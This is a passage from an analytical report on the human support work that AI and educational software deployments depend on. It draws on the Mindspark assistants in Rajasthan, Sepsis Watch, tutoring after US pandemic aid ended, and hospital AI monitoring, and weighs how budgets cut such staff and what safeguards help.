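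Hospitals sometimes drop a tool that isn't worth this effort. UC Davis Health piloted BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, for about a year. The nurse Melissa Beebe says its alerts were vague, that checking them often turned up nothing, and that nurses spotted the sickest patients before the device did. The hospital decided the device had no clear advantage over the monitors already in use.

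### Work that is missing from the budget

Unrecorded work doesn't appear in cost estimates. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues estimate that getting Sepsis Watch into use took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the many students and trainees who helped. Publishing that figure was unusually open, but it mostly covers building and introducing the system. The weekly reports to the committee in charge covered the number of patients on the lists, how long they waited there and whether they got treatment on time, but not how long nurses spent reading records or trying to reach a doctor.

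If the nurse spends 15 minutes on each of the 21 patients a day, the work takes about 1,900 hours a year, roughly one full-time job, and would exceed the 8,000 hours after a little over four years. If several nurses share it among their other duties, a budget may not show it. A manager could then cut the rapid response team for reasons unrelated to sepsis without realising that anybody had been following up the alerts. The tablet would still display the alerts, and the loss might appear only later, as a gradual rise in late treatments.

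The work behind a deployed system is easy to miss when it goes well. In an editorial in *Science & Technology Studies*, Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala (2025) observe that good maintenance prevents breakdowns, so it looks as if nothing interesting has happened.

Claims about saved time have the same weakness. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya has taken over nurses' phone calls to patients before a heart procedure. The head of the unit told Scientific American that it had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. But another Mount Sinai nurse testified to the city council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. It isn't clear whether the 200-hour figure subtracts the time spent checking. If it doesn't, just under two hours of checking per working day would cancel the saving.

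### Start-up work and permanent work

Some of this work may be needed only while a system is being introduced. If so, an organisation can safely plan to do less of it later, and a study done in the first few months will overestimate how much support the system needs.

Duke's experience partly supports this view. In the four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between nurses and doctors, work it wouldn't need to repeat every year. The early confusion about the calls eased as people got used to them. After Sandhu's interviews, the hospital also stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

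Other tasks recur with every patient or alert. Staff have to read each new patient's record and reach a busy doctor, and they may have to reintroduce PARO to a resident with dementia each time. At Goshen Health, an American health system that improved its sepsis care, keeping the gains "requires ongoing calibration" of the alerts, according to Infection Control Today (2026).

To tell the two kinds of work apart, researchers could measure support hours repeatedly over a year or two. A simple model is

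H(t) = S(t) + c × n(t),

where H is the total support hours in month t, S is the start-up work, n is the number of alerts and c is the lasting work per alert. Suppose a hospital has 600 alerts every month, and support takes 200 hours in the first month, 120 in the sixth and 100 in both the twelfth and the twenty-fourth. The start-up work has then faded, leaving about ten minutes per alert. If the total had instead fallen almost to zero, nearly all of it would have been start-up work.

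Support hours alone could mislead, because the time nurses spend on alerts also falls when they stop reading records. Observers would need to check that staff still did the same tasks and that patients still got prompt treatment. They should also watch what happens when new doctors arrive or the software changes. If support hours jump each time, a hospital with high staff turnover may have to keep paying for "start-up" work.

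Most of these studies were too short to settle the matter. Sandhu finished interviewing within six months of the launch, and the PARO sessions in Indiana lasted eight weeks. Alastalo and Lehto stayed long enough to see that breakdowns came mostly in the early months, while requests for help continued. The organisation could have avoided those requests by building its own version of the program with links to the mistakes, but it was short of money and about to replace its record system, so its staff kept answering the emails.

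## What happened when support was reduced

*Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) describes a school programme in the Indian state of Rajasthan that cut its support staff while researchers were still measuring results. The programme used Mindspark, the adaptive software from the Delhi trial. For two years every school had its own assistant, and in the third year several schools shared one.

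### Two years with an assistant in every school

The trial covered 80 government schools in four districts. The researchers paired schools of similar size within each district, and a lottery gave one school in each pair a computer lab with Mindspark. About 6,500 pupils a year, in grades 1 to 8, used the 40 labs. Each grade had six lab periods a week, split between mathematics and Hindi, in place of ordinary lessons. Pupils often shared a computer.

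Each school with a lab also got a locally hired lab-in-charge, paid about 10,000 rupees ($150) a month. These assistants looked after the computers and helped pupils log in, but they did no teaching. The regular teacher was supposed to come to the lab, answer questions and keep pupils working. The assistants also helped to win teachers over, because they kept the labs from adding to teachers' administrative work.

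After 18 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools scored 0.22 SD higher in mathematics and 0.20 SD higher in Hindi than pupils in the control schools. Control pupils had gained 0.47 and 0.31 SD over the same period, so the programme raised gains by about half in mathematics and two-thirds in Hindi. It did not improve results in the official school exams, probably because the software mostly set work below pupils' grade level. Like the Delhi trial, this one tested a whole package, so the results can't show how much the assistants contributed.

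### One assistant for three or four schools

Apart from the hardware, the assistants were the programme's largest cost. Its funders and the state government wanted a cheaper version that either shared the assistants among schools or did without them. From July 2019, early in the third year, each assistant rotated among three or four schools.

Use of Mindspark quickly fell to about half the previous year's level. The software records every pupil's sessions, so the people running the programme noticed the drop early and worked with the schools to solve the problems. By November, use was back to where it had been a year before, but total use for the year was about 15 percent lower.

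| | Second year: one assistant per school | Third year: one per three or four schools |
|---|---|---|
| Practice per pupil, mathematics | 31.6 hours | 29.3 hours |
| Practice per pupil, Hindi | 27.1 hours | 21.8 hours |
| Gain over the year, mathematics | 0.14 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Gain over the year, Hindi | 0.12 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Gain per ten hours, mathematics | 0.07 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Gain per ten hours, Hindi | 0.06 SD | 0.08 SD |
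| Cost per pupil | $37 | $25 |

The yearly gains come from comparing pupils in Mindspark and control schools who had the same scores a year earlier. This is weaker evidence than the 18-month result, because the lottery made the two groups alike only at the start of the trial. The estimates are also too imprecise to show whether the cut did no harm or removed most of the benefit. The yearly gain fell by 0.04 SD in mathematics (95 percent interval −0.07 to 0.15) and by 0.05 SD in Hindi (−0.05 to 0.15). These intervals are rough and treat the two years as independent.

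All 40 schools lost their full-time assistant at the same time, so they could not be compared with schools that kept one. The programme could have used a lottery to decide which schools would share an assistant first, much as the Melbourne hospitals did when they withdrew weekend physiotherapy ward by ward.

The testing also changed in the third year, when the researchers visited the homes of pupils who were absent on test day. These pupils had probably missed more school, and so more Mindspark sessions, than the others. Including them could have lowered the measured gain even if every school had kept its assistant.

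### Less practice or worse practice?

Muralidharan and Singh think the gains fell because pupils practised less, not because each hour of practice helped them less. In mathematics, pupils gained 0.07 SD for every ten hours of practice in both years. Keen pupils practise more and might do better anyway, which could inflate this figure. But in the Delhi trial, the same kind of estimate was close to an estimate based on the lottery, so the bias is probably not large.

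However, the fall in practice seems too small to explain the whole decline. Pupils did 2.3 fewer hours of mathematics, which at 0.007 SD an hour would account for about 0.016 SD, less than half of the 0.04 SD decline. In Hindi, the 5.3 lost hours would account for 0.03 to 0.04 SD of the 0.05 SD decline. The rest could be due to chance, the home visits or something else the staff did. The gain per hour is also uncertain, and in mathematics it could have fallen by more than half without the study detecting it.

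In November and December 2019, when use had recovered, observers visited 95 lab periods. The teacher was in the room in 52 percent of observations and the assistant in 30 percent, about what one would expect from someone covering three or four schools. Neither was there in at least 18 percent of observations. Yet 75 percent of pupils were working actively, and only 1 percent were stuck because of a technical problem. Another 11 percent were guessing or clicking at random. Pupils may have behaved better because an observer was watching, but it seems a well-established lab can run for a while without an assistant.

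Muralidharan and Singh suspect that teachers had been leaving the labs to the assistants, which would explain why use fell so suddenly. Teachers may have made more effort once they knew that somebody was checking the logs, though the study can't test this. Oreopoulos and colleagues, who ran the Uttar Pradesh trial, cite the halving of use as evidence that adult supervision matters. That is a fair reading of the first few months, but the recovery suggests that checking remotely and following up with schools can replace part of an assistant's presence.

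The third year's results may understate how well permanent sharing would work, because that year included a disruption that might not happen again. They may also overstate it, because managers give few programmes as much attention as one in the middle of a trial. The pandemic closed the schools in March 2020, before a second year with shared assistants could show which was true.

### What the cut saved

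The cost per pupil fell from $37 to $25, with the hardware spread over five years. Dividing each year's gain by its cost gives the amount of learning that $100 bought:

| Gain per $100 | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.38 SD | 0.40 SD |
| Hindi | 0.32 SD | 0.28 SD |

The cut reduced how much pupils gained but hardly changed the gain per dollar. Whether it was a good idea therefore depends on how the savings were used. The money that paid for 6,500 pupils at $37 each would pay for about 9,600 at $25. If a state used the savings to reach those extra pupils, the total gain across all pupils would be about 6 percent higher in mathematics and 14 percent lower in Hindi. If it spent the savings on something else, its pupils would learn less than with full support.

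Reducing support saved the programme $12 per pupil but lowered gains by an estimated 0.04 SD in mathematics and 0.05 SD in Hindi, or 0.33 and 0.42 SD per $100 saved. This is about as much learning per dollar as the rest of the budget produced. The uncertainty in the yearly gains also applies to these figures, so they are best read as showing that the cut did not clearly make the programme more cost-effective.

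The assistants' pay also doesn't seem to account for the whole saving. At 10,000 rupees a month, 40 assistants would cost about $69,000 a year, and the 10 to 13 needed to cover the same schools in rotation would cost $17,000 to $22,000. That would save around $50,000, but the programme's running costs fell by $80,000, from $150,000 to $70,000. Running costs, which also covered training and work with teachers and principals, had already fallen by $30,000 the year before, when every school still had an assistant.

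If the programme had saved only the assistants' pay, the third year would have cost about $29 or $30 per pupil. The gain per $100 would then have been about 0.34 SD in mathematics and 0.24 SD in Hindi, both lower than before the cut. These figures may slightly understate the gain per $100, because fewer assistants also need less training and management.

The cut looks better for a state that already has computer labs. Such a state pays only the running costs, which fell from about $23 to $11 per pupil, so the gain per $100 of running costs rose from 0.61 to 0.91 SD in mathematics and from 0.52 to 0.64 SD in Hindi. The state could reach twice as many pupils for the same money, but each pupil would gain perhaps 30 to 40 percent less.

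Later versions of Mindspark have cut support further, to the equivalent of one assistant for every eight schools. An assistant with three or four schools can spend a day and a half or two days a week at each, but one with eight can spend only about three days a month at each. By 2024–25 the software was in 2,217 government schools with over 266,000 pupils, and Global Innovation Fund's *Educational Initiatives* later put the total at more than 5,000 schools and 600,000 pupils.

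It is unclear how much pupils learn with so little support. Muralidharan and Singh give no test results for schools where one assistant is shared among eight. The Global Innovation Fund, which helped to pay for the Rajasthan programme, says that "consistent" use of Mindspark adds the equivalent of about two-thirds of a year of schooling on average. But thin staffing may make use inconsistent, so this figure could be far too high for a school that rarely sees its assistant.

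### Usage logs as an early warning

Without the logs, the first sign of trouble in Rajasthan might have been the test results in February, seven months after the cut. If use had stayed at half its old level all year, pupils would have lost about 16 hours of mathematics practice. At a gain of 0.007 SD an hour, that would have lowered their scores by about 0.11 SD, most of the previous year's gain. The actual fall in use would have lowered them by about 0.02 SD.

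J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* describes practice time as a simple, cheap way to track how well such a programme is running. An education department could compare each school's weekly practice minutes per pupil with the same weeks of the previous year, and phone any school where they had dropped sharply. A clinic could track unresolved alerts in a similar way, as Penda did.

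Logs can overstate useful practice, though. They included time from the 11 percent of pupils who were guessing or clicking at random, and when two pupils shared a computer, both got credit for the session. Schools might also increase the minutes logged without improving learning. For example, if officials ranked schools by practice time, a busy teacher could log in the whole class and leave the pupils unsupervised. Occasional tests and unannounced visits would help to catch this.

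Somebody also has to act on the warning. In Rajasthan, a team could work with 40 schools until use recovered, but could not do that for 5,000. The people who read the logs and phone the schools are support staff too, so if a department cut them along with the assistants, nobody would see the warnings.

### Replacing tutors' time with software

The Rajasthan programme cut its assistants' time and put little in its place. American schools have tried replacing some of their tutors' time with software. *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?* (Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of the trial in which ninth-graders in Chicago and New York alternated between software and a tutor from the non-profit Saga Education. This arrangement cost about 30 percent less than daily tutoring.

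The argument for alternating is that software and tutors do partly the same job. Both can set work at a pupil's level, but only a tutor offers a human relationship, which may help the pupil keep going. If pupils benefit most from their first hours on software and later hours bore them, a school can replace some tutoring with little loss of learning, but replacing all of it would reduce learning much more.

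The trial's results fit this argument, at least for test scores, since the gain of 0.23 SD was close to that from daily tutoring in an earlier trial. But the improvement in pupils' mathematics grades and the fall in the number of courses they failed were both only about half as large as in the earlier trial. The switch may have removed some benefit that the tests didn't measure. However, the two trials took place in different years and partly in different cities, so comparing their results doesn't give strong evidence about the effect of the switch.

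Pupils also sat at the same table as the tutor on their software days, and Saga hired two directors to oversee the use of the technology. The trial therefore halved each pupil's teaching from a tutor without leaving anyone to work alone. It did not test sending the software group to an unsupervised computer room.

In 2023–24, eight American school systems tried tutoring on a larger scale, some with cheaper models based on this one. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) gives results for about 16,000 pupils assigned by lottery to tutoring or to their usual schooling.

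| | Standard tutoring | Cheaper models |
|---|---|---|
| Typical design | Four pupils or fewer per tutor | Up to eight pupils per tutor, usually with software |
| Cost per pupil | About $2,000 | About $1,200 |
| Hours received by those who took part | 17 | 13 |
| Gain for those who took part | 0.055 SD | 0.085 SD |

The cheaper models did at least as well, but this doesn't mean that schools can cut back on tutors without losing anything. Two of the eight systems didn't try a cheaper model. In Chicago, the two kinds of tutoring were in different schools, and only the standard kind covered reading. The averages therefore compare partly different pupils and subjects.

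Both gains were much smaller than in the Saga trials, where pupils got between 34 and 82 hours. Bhatt and colleagues estimate that pupils learned about as much per minute as in those trials, and conclude that the main problem was too little tutoring time. Many programmes started only in the spring. Districts also planned less tutoring than Saga had provided and then fell short of their own plans, often because tutoring competed with other school activities. Pupils got less tutoring even though the districts had hired tutors, so paying for staff doesn't guarantee that pupils get much of their time. The control pupils may also have had more help than those in earlier trials, since over 80 percent of the schools' tutoring coordinators reported that more than three-quarters of their pupils had access to learning software.

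The Greenville school district in South Carolina tested something close to removing the tutor. In three middle schools, a lottery assigned about 2,000 pupils to online mathematics tutoring in groups of three, to software on their own, or to neither. The tutors used teaching materials from the same software. Both kinds of session ran for half an hour three times a week, during homeroom.

Pupils offered a tutor scored 0.10 SD higher than the control group (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.18). Those offered only the software scored 0.03 SD higher (−0.05 to 0.10), which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two is about 0.08 SD, with a rough interval from zero to 0.15, so the tutors probably helped. Some control pupils also used the software, which may have hidden a small benefit from it, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the tutor and software-only groups.

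Participating pupils in both groups attended about 20 of the 60 planned sessions. The tutors therefore didn't raise attendance, and any advantage must have come from what happened during the sessions. In Rajasthan, by contrast, the assistants did no teaching and seem to have helped mostly by getting the software used. If Greenville had replaced its tutors with software, its attendance records would have looked the same, so a manager who relied on them would not have noticed any loss of benefit.

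### After the staff leave

When support ends, the pupils who had it may keep some of what they learned, but next year's pupils benefit only if the school carries on using the system.

In Rajasthan, about 60 to 70 percent of a gain in test scores lasted from one year to the next. This explains why the total effect barely grew in the third year, even though pupils kept learning from the software. If 65 percent of the 0.22 SD gain in mathematics lasted and the third year added 0.10 SD, the total would be

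0.65 × 0.22 + 0.10 ≈ 0.24 SD,

which is what the researchers measured. If the programme had instead stopped after the second year, the advantage would have shrunk to about 0.14 SD by the end of the third. A shared assistant was therefore a good deal better than no programme, even if it was worse than a full-time one.

Some of the benefit of Saga's tutoring also lasted. Halfway through the following school year, the first group of tutored pupils had mathematics grades 0.15 points higher than they would otherwise have had, on a scale where a full letter grade is one point. The difference had been 0.21 points at the same stage of the tutoring year. The second group, whose tutoring the pandemic cut short after about half a year, showed no significant lasting effect.

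Duflo, Kiessel and Lucas tested several ways of helping pupils in Ghana who had fallen behind, including remedial lessons led by assistants (*Experimental Evidence on Four Policies to Increase Learning at Scale*, 2024). The approaches, none of which relied on software, raised scores by about 0.1 SD, and the gains lasted after the programme ended. The assistants followed the programme more closely than teachers did, but less closely as time went on, so support can weaken even while the staff are still in their jobs.

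The Uttar Pradesh trial may show whether schools keep using a system after their assistants leave. Under the trial's registered plan, *In-School Support to Teachers for Implementing Computer Assisted Learning Effectively* (Oreopoulos, 2024), the assistants would train teachers to run the Khan Academy sessions themselves, and the researchers would record how much pupils used the site the following year. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, includes no follow-up results.

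If practice stays near the 47 minutes a week that pupils averaged with an assistant, a year of support may be enough to establish the habit. If it falls to about 7 minutes, as in the schools without an assistant, the schools probably need a permanent one.

A figure in between would be harder to interpret. In *What a Randomized Control Trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, Teaches Us*, Agarwal argues that even 15 minutes a week can help pupils make considerable progress. Agarwal works for Khan Academy and is one of the trial's authors. The claim comes from comparing pupils who chose to practise for different amounts of time, so part of the difference in progress may be due to keenness. A maths test in both groups of schools at the end of the follow-up year would better show whether 15 minutes is enough.

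## Whether budgets predictably remove the support

The Rajasthan programme shows that budgets can remove support, but not how often they do. To call such cuts predictable, researchers would need a list of pilots drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, with a record of each pilot's support staff one, two and five years later.

The list has to come first because a search for examples afterwards finds dramatic cases, such as a tutoring company that closes overnight, and misses the school that quietly keeps its lab assistant. The record should also cover staff hours per user as well as total hours. If a district halves both its tutors and the number of pupils they teach, each remaining pupil gets as much help as before.

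The five-year follow-up matters because small risks add up. Suppose an organisation has a 10 percent chance each year of cutting a support post. Cuts would look rare after one year, when 90 percent of such posts would remain, but only 59 percent (0.9⁵) would remain after five years.

No dataset like this seems to exist for AI systems, and long follow-ups are scarce in healthcare generally. In *Built to last?*, a review of research on whether healthcare programmes last, only 23.4 percent of the studies looked at programmes five years or more after they began, and many claimed success after one or two years. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) found direct evidence of only one permanent shutdown among AI systems that help to run hospitals. The case for expecting cuts therefore rests mostly on economic reasoning and on programmes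 that resemble AI pilots in some ways.

### Reasons to expect cuts

A school buys a computer once but pays an assistant every month, so the assistant's pay comes up in every budget. The difference is smaller for language models, because the software is a recurring cost too. Three Taiwanese hospitals use a language model to draft nurses' handover notes, and Wang and Wang report that it costs $1,871 to $2,464 a month to run. A manager who needed to save money could cancel the model instead of cutting a support job. But the job may be easier to cut, because the system would still appear to run without its support staff, while cancelling the model would visibly end the programme. Nobody seems to have tested this.

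Support staff are also easy to leave out of the plan. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, in which only 28 percent reported implementation costs and 57 percent reported operating costs. Support posts left out of the business case may be hard to defend later.

Many pilots run on temporary grants. *Action planning for building public health program sustainability*, a trial of training for American state health programmes, cites an estimate that up to 40 percent of programmes close within two years of losing their funding, which implies that at least 60 percent last longer. The estimate counts only programmes that closed, not those that carried on with fewer staff.

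Another reason is that the staff may be paid from one budget while the gains go to another. *Afterhours telehealth in Australian residential aged care facilities* evaluated a service that gives care homes medical advice by video at night and at weekends. The service isn't AI, but it depends on a nurse in the home, and overstretched staff may call an ambulance instead. The home pays for the nurse, while much of the saving from avoided ambulance trips goes to somebody else. Many interviewees worried about who would fund the service in future, which fits the theory but isn't evidence of an actual cut.

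Finally, an organisation may have bought the system to save labour, so hiring people to support it looks like a failure of the plan. The Taiwanese hospitals estimated that their tool saved 474 to 981 nursing hours a month, or about three to six full-time jobs. But nurses still had to check and correct every note, and each nurse presumably saved only a little time. As Wang and Wang point out, a saved minute doesn't help the budget unless it changes something like overtime or staffing. A manager who had promised savings might cut posts to produce them, or might find no whole post to cut.

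### Do programmes lose their staff as they grow?

Programmes often work less well when they expand, and thinner staffing is one possible cause. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 randomised trials of human tutoring and found an average gain of 0.42 SD. The gain was 0.55 SD in programmes for fewer than 100 pupils. In American programmes that used standardised tests, it was 0.21 SD when 400 to 999 pupils were tutored and 0.16 SD when 1,000 or more were. The last figure is very imprecise because only nine of the 265 trials were that large.

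Larger programmes offered less intensive tutoring in some ways. Those with over 400 pupils were about 10 percentage points less likely to offer one-to-one tutoring than those with fewer than 100. The largest averaged 27 hours of tutoring, compared with 39 in programmes for 100 to 399 pupils. But larger programmes were slightly more likely to use teachers or teaching assistants as tutors and to supervise their tutors closely.

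Kraft and colleagues then adjusted for these features and for differences between the studies, such as the type of test and the decade. The link between size and effect weakened by only about 30 percent, so the staffing differences they could measure probably explain less than a third of the decline.

Part of the rest may be unrelated to how well the programmes ran. The smaller programmes served more of the pupils who may have the most to gain. Their share of English learners, for example, was 13 percentage points higher. Small trials may also recruit pupils with similar scores. That makes the standard deviation smaller, so the same gain in marks looks larger when researchers divide by it. The trials compared different programmes, so they can't show whether any one programme lost staff as it grew.

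Good staffing doesn't guarantee large gains either. Nashville's schools hired their own teachers as tutors and got pupils to attend often. According to Kraft and colleagues, the programme reached over 4,000 pupils and raised reading scores by 0.09 SD but had no average effect in mathematics. SCALE Initiative's *Why Hasn’t Tutoring Been More Effective?* describes two programmes in a large urban district that produced no overall gains in 2022–23 and 2023–24. Federal pandemic aid was still available in those years, so its loss can't explain the results.

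An experiment in Kenya shows that a programme can fail at scale even when its budget includes the staff. The experiment covered 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*. The programme hired extra teachers on short-term contracts. Pupils' scores rose where a non-governmental organisation ran it and did not change where the government did. *Scaling Up What Works*, by Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, attributes the failure to practical constraints and political forces that arose as the programme expanded, and J-PAL mentions political resistance and weak administration.

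The economist John List explains such losses more broadly and calls them a drop in "voltage". In a passage that Muralidharan and Singh quote, he says researchers are in effect running "efficacy tests on steroids without telling outsiders." Muralidharan and Singh add that donors and journals reward strong results, which encourages researchers and the organisations they work with to invest in unusually good implementation while a trial is small. On this account, a full-size programme starts with less support because the pilot had more than an ordinary budget would pay for, even if nobody decides to cut it.

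### American tutoring after the pandemic aid

The end of federal pandemic aid to American schools comes closest to a test of what happens when temporary money runs out. The aid totaled $190 billion, and by March 2024 schools had spent an estimated $4.4 billion of it on tutoring and similar help. Most of the tutors taught pupils themselves rather than helping them use an AI system, but they were a recurring staff cost paid for with temporary money, as facilitators often are.

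Some of the cuts were abrupt. Schools had expected to spend the last of the aid by the end of the 2024–25 school year, but the US Department of Education cut off access on 28 March 2025. Banerji (2025), in *Tutoring Programs Are in Limbo After the Expiration of COVID Relief Aid*, reports that Baltimore lost access to $48 million and immediately stopped tutoring at 28 sites. The District of Columbia expected to end tutoring for 1,900 pupils. New Jersey's education department risked losing a literacy specialist whose work, helping schools run their catch-up programmes, was close to a facilitator's.

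Even programmes that seemed to work were sometimes cut back. Tutoring in Indianapolis appeared to have raised achievement, but the district scaled it down as the funding ended, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *IPS cuts back tutoring as federal COVID aid expires*.

The decline appears much gentler nationally. EdChoice's *A Kaleidoscope View of K–12 Tutoring in America* uses official survey data and reports that the share of public schools offering tutoring fell from 51 percent in December 2022 to 49 percent in October 2024 and 43 percent by June 2025. It is unclear exactly what this series measures, because EdChoice describes it as the share offering at least one type of tutoring, but Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reports an official figure of 87 percent for any tutoring in May 2024. The survey's questions also changed between rounds, so the size of the fall is less certain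 than its direction.

In *How is high-impact tutoring enduring after ESSER?*, Lu, Hashim and colleagues surveyed 35 districts after the aid ended and interviewed administrators in 15 of them. Their study comes closest to the follow-up that would test the claim.

| What happened to the tutoring programme | Districts |
|---|---|
| Paused or disrupted | 8 |
| Became much smaller | 8 |
| Stayed about the same size | 11 |
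| Grew | 8 |

Sixteen of the 35 districts, or 46 percent, paused or shrank their programmes. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers had hoped for 100 districts, got too few replies and turned to districts in their own network. Even a random sample of this size would have a 95 percent interval of about 29 to 62 percent. Districts that had kept their tutoring may also have been more willing to answer.

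A smaller programme didn't always mean less support for each pupil. One manager in a large urban district told Lu and colleagues that staff could now check progress every week and oversee schools closely, which they couldn't do when the programme was bigger. The pupils who stayed may have had better help than before, though those who lost their places were worse off.

Cuts can also affect a school through its supplier. FEV Tutor, whose staff used Tutor CoPilot in the trial, shut down on 25 January, according to Charles County Public Schools, one of its customers. The district said that the company cited financial challenges and that all scheduled sessions were cancelled. The 74's *Major Virtual Tutoring Provider Shuts Down; Experts Cite Lack of Evidence* dates the closure to early 2025, as relief funds were running out. The Department of Education cut off the remaining aid two months later,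 so that decision can't have caused the closure, though the expected end of the money may have contributed.

Another large company, Varsity Tutors for Schools, closed later. Experts told The 74 that it closed partly because of lost funding and partly because districts increasingly wanted proof of results, which the company couldn't supply. If its tutoring wasn't helping, ending it may have done pupils little harm. Counting lost tutors would not distinguish this closure from the cuts in Indianapolis, where the tutoring seemed to work.

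Counting only losses can also mislead. In December 2024, the US education department's statistics centre (NCES) reported in *Public School Leaders Reports Suggest No Overall Change* that 31 percent of public schools had lost teaching posts since the previous year. But it found no overall change in the number of posts, so gains elsewhere must have roughly balanced the losses.

### Hospitals and care homes

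Official hospital data cover who is responsible for AI tools, but not how much time anyone spends on them. ONC, the US government's health technology office, reports that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79 percent monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58 percent monitored all or most. A special committee shared responsibility for evaluation at 66 percent of these hospitals, as did department leaders at 60 percent and IT staff at 41 percent.

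These figures can't show whether hospitals are cutting support. The question about monitoring was new in 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare. A committee can also be accountable even if none of its members have time for the work. Wang and Wang cite interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum" in which monitoring was fragmented and undervalued. Some hospitals may have no support to cut because they never paid for it.

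At Stanford, auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. If other models took as long, a hospital with 20 models would need about 1,150 hours for each round of audits, or roughly two-thirds of a year's full-time work for one person.

Skipping this work saves money immediately, but the harm may go unnoticed. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model to predict which cancer patients may die soon, so that doctors will talk to them about their wishes. During the pandemic, the model became 7 percentage points worse at identifying patients who would die. Staff discovered this in a routine check, but by then the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. Without the check, the failures could have continued.

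Recent disputes over nurse staffing are harder to interpret. In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association told a city council committee that large private hospitals were spending on executives and AI projects while wards were short of nurses. By mid-January 2026, 15,000 nurses in the city were on strike for safer staffing and workplace protections, Scientific American reports. The dispute was about nursing in general, so it doesn't show that AI spending caused the shortages or that hospitals removed nurses who supported AI tools. But a general shortage could leave nurses with less time to check alerts.

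There is even less evidence about care homes and local councils. No official figures seem to separate their spending on care technology from their spending on staff who help people use it.

### Programmes that kept their staff or needed fewer

Many programmes have found permanent funding. Nashville's school district persuaded the city to include tutoring in its budget by showing it pupils' results, attendance rates, teaching hours and the number of tutors. Louisiana passed a law requiring districts to provide intensive tutoring during the school day for pupils from kindergarten to fifth grade who are behind, and set aside $30 million for it in 2024–25. By 2025, nearly half of the states either offered grants for tutoring or helped to pay for it through their school funding formulas, according to The 74's *COVID Relief Funds are Gone, But More States Commit to High-Impact Tutoring*. The steep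 drop in access to tutoring that the researcher Susanna Loeb had feared did not happen.

Legislation protects a programme better than a grant does, but laws can also expire. The National Student Support Accelerator, a tutoring research centre at Stanford, noted that Colorado's tutoring programme had its own legislation and was still due to expire in 2026.

Other districts made the staff cheaper or harder to separate from ordinary school work. One large urban district in Lu and colleagues' study pays high school pupils to tutor in six elementary schools, for $150,000 a year. A small suburban district merged its tutors into its existing system for pupils who need extra help. It kept a coach to work with both groups of staff, so cutting that coach would now affect more than the tutoring programme.

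Support can also shrink because people need less of it. Kelli Bottger, who worked on Louisiana's law, expects districts to spend less on tutoring as more pupils catch up. Duke's hospital stopped requiring some of the nurses' calls once they had become unnecessary. In Nigeria, a project that used digital tools to support maternal health services ended in March 2019. *Sustainability of the Effects and Impacts of Using Digital Technology* reports that four of the project's five outcomes, including better staff motivation, had lasted a year later. The evidence is stories from health workers and other groups, so it can't show how much of each benefit remained.

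A cut can be worthwhile even when it lowers the benefit for each user, if the savings are used to reach more people, as they could have been in Rajasthan.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that budgets remove support staff. Most of the districts Lu and colleagues studied did not cut back or pause their tutoring, but nearly half did, and the sample probably over-represents districts that kept it. That is enough for a buyer to treat the loss of staff as a serious risk, especially when a temporary grant pays for them. Districts that stopped or greatly reduced their tutoring often reported high prices from outside companies, little capacity to run tutoring themselves and poor records of results. A buyer can check for all three before a pilot starts.

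### Safeguards before and after the purchase

One safeguard is to test the version the organisation will be able to afford. Muralidharan and Singh recommend three stages. Researchers first find out whether the basic idea works under good conditions. They then redesign the programme for ordinary staffing and budgets, and test that version in a second experiment. The government expands the programme only after this second test, and continues to monitor how well it runs.

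The second experiment matters because a cheaper version can be worse than no programme at all. Muralidharan and Singh cite Kerwin and Thornton (2021), who studied a highly effective programme that taught children to read in their mother tongue and found that a reduced-cost version had sharply negative effects. But testing only the cheap version would also be risky, since a poor result might lead a government to abandon a programme that would work with a little more support. If funds allow, researchers could test two staffing levels that a government could realistically pay for.

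The test also has to match the staffing that schools eventually get. Mindspark's 18-month trial was meant to test a model that could expand, but it is weak evidence for the later, more thinly staffed versions.

Another safeguard is to include the staff in the price. Suppose a district pays 20,000 dollars a year for reading software and needs a coordinator who costs 30,000 dollars a year, which a grant covers for the first year only. Over five years, the software costs 100,000 dollars and the coordinator 150,000. A school board that looks only at the software misses more than half of the total, including the 120,000 dollars it will have to find for the coordinator after the grant ends. Before signing, the board should decide which budget that money will come from.

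If the board isn't sure that it can keep the coordinator, it can allow for this when it compares products. In the earlier invented example, the first world's package raises scores by 10 points with a facilitator and by 1 point without one. If the chance of keeping the facilitator is p, the expected gain is

10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 9p.

With a 60 percent chance, the expected gain is 6.4 points. If that chance were below about 44 percent, a less impressive product that reliably adds 5 points without a facilitator would be the better choice at the same price.

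Some staff costs involve no new spending. Wang and Wang distinguish the work people do, the value of their time and the money that leaves the budget. A hospital that records only payments will treat a nurse's checks as free, although they take time from other care.

How well a contract can protect the support depends on who employs the staff. If the supplier provides coaches, the contract can specify their hours and lower the price if they don't turn up. If the school employs the assistant, a contract with the software company gives her little protection, and a line in the school's own budget would protect her more. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that hospitals and suppliers use their purchasing arrangements to settle who monitors what. That should keep each side from assuming the other is doing it, but it doesn't guarantee that either has enough people.

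Contracts also can't keep a bankrupt supplier in business. Charles County had a contract with FEV and learned over a weekend that the company had closed. A district could at least limit its losses by paying for sessions after they take place and keeping copies of pupils' progress records.

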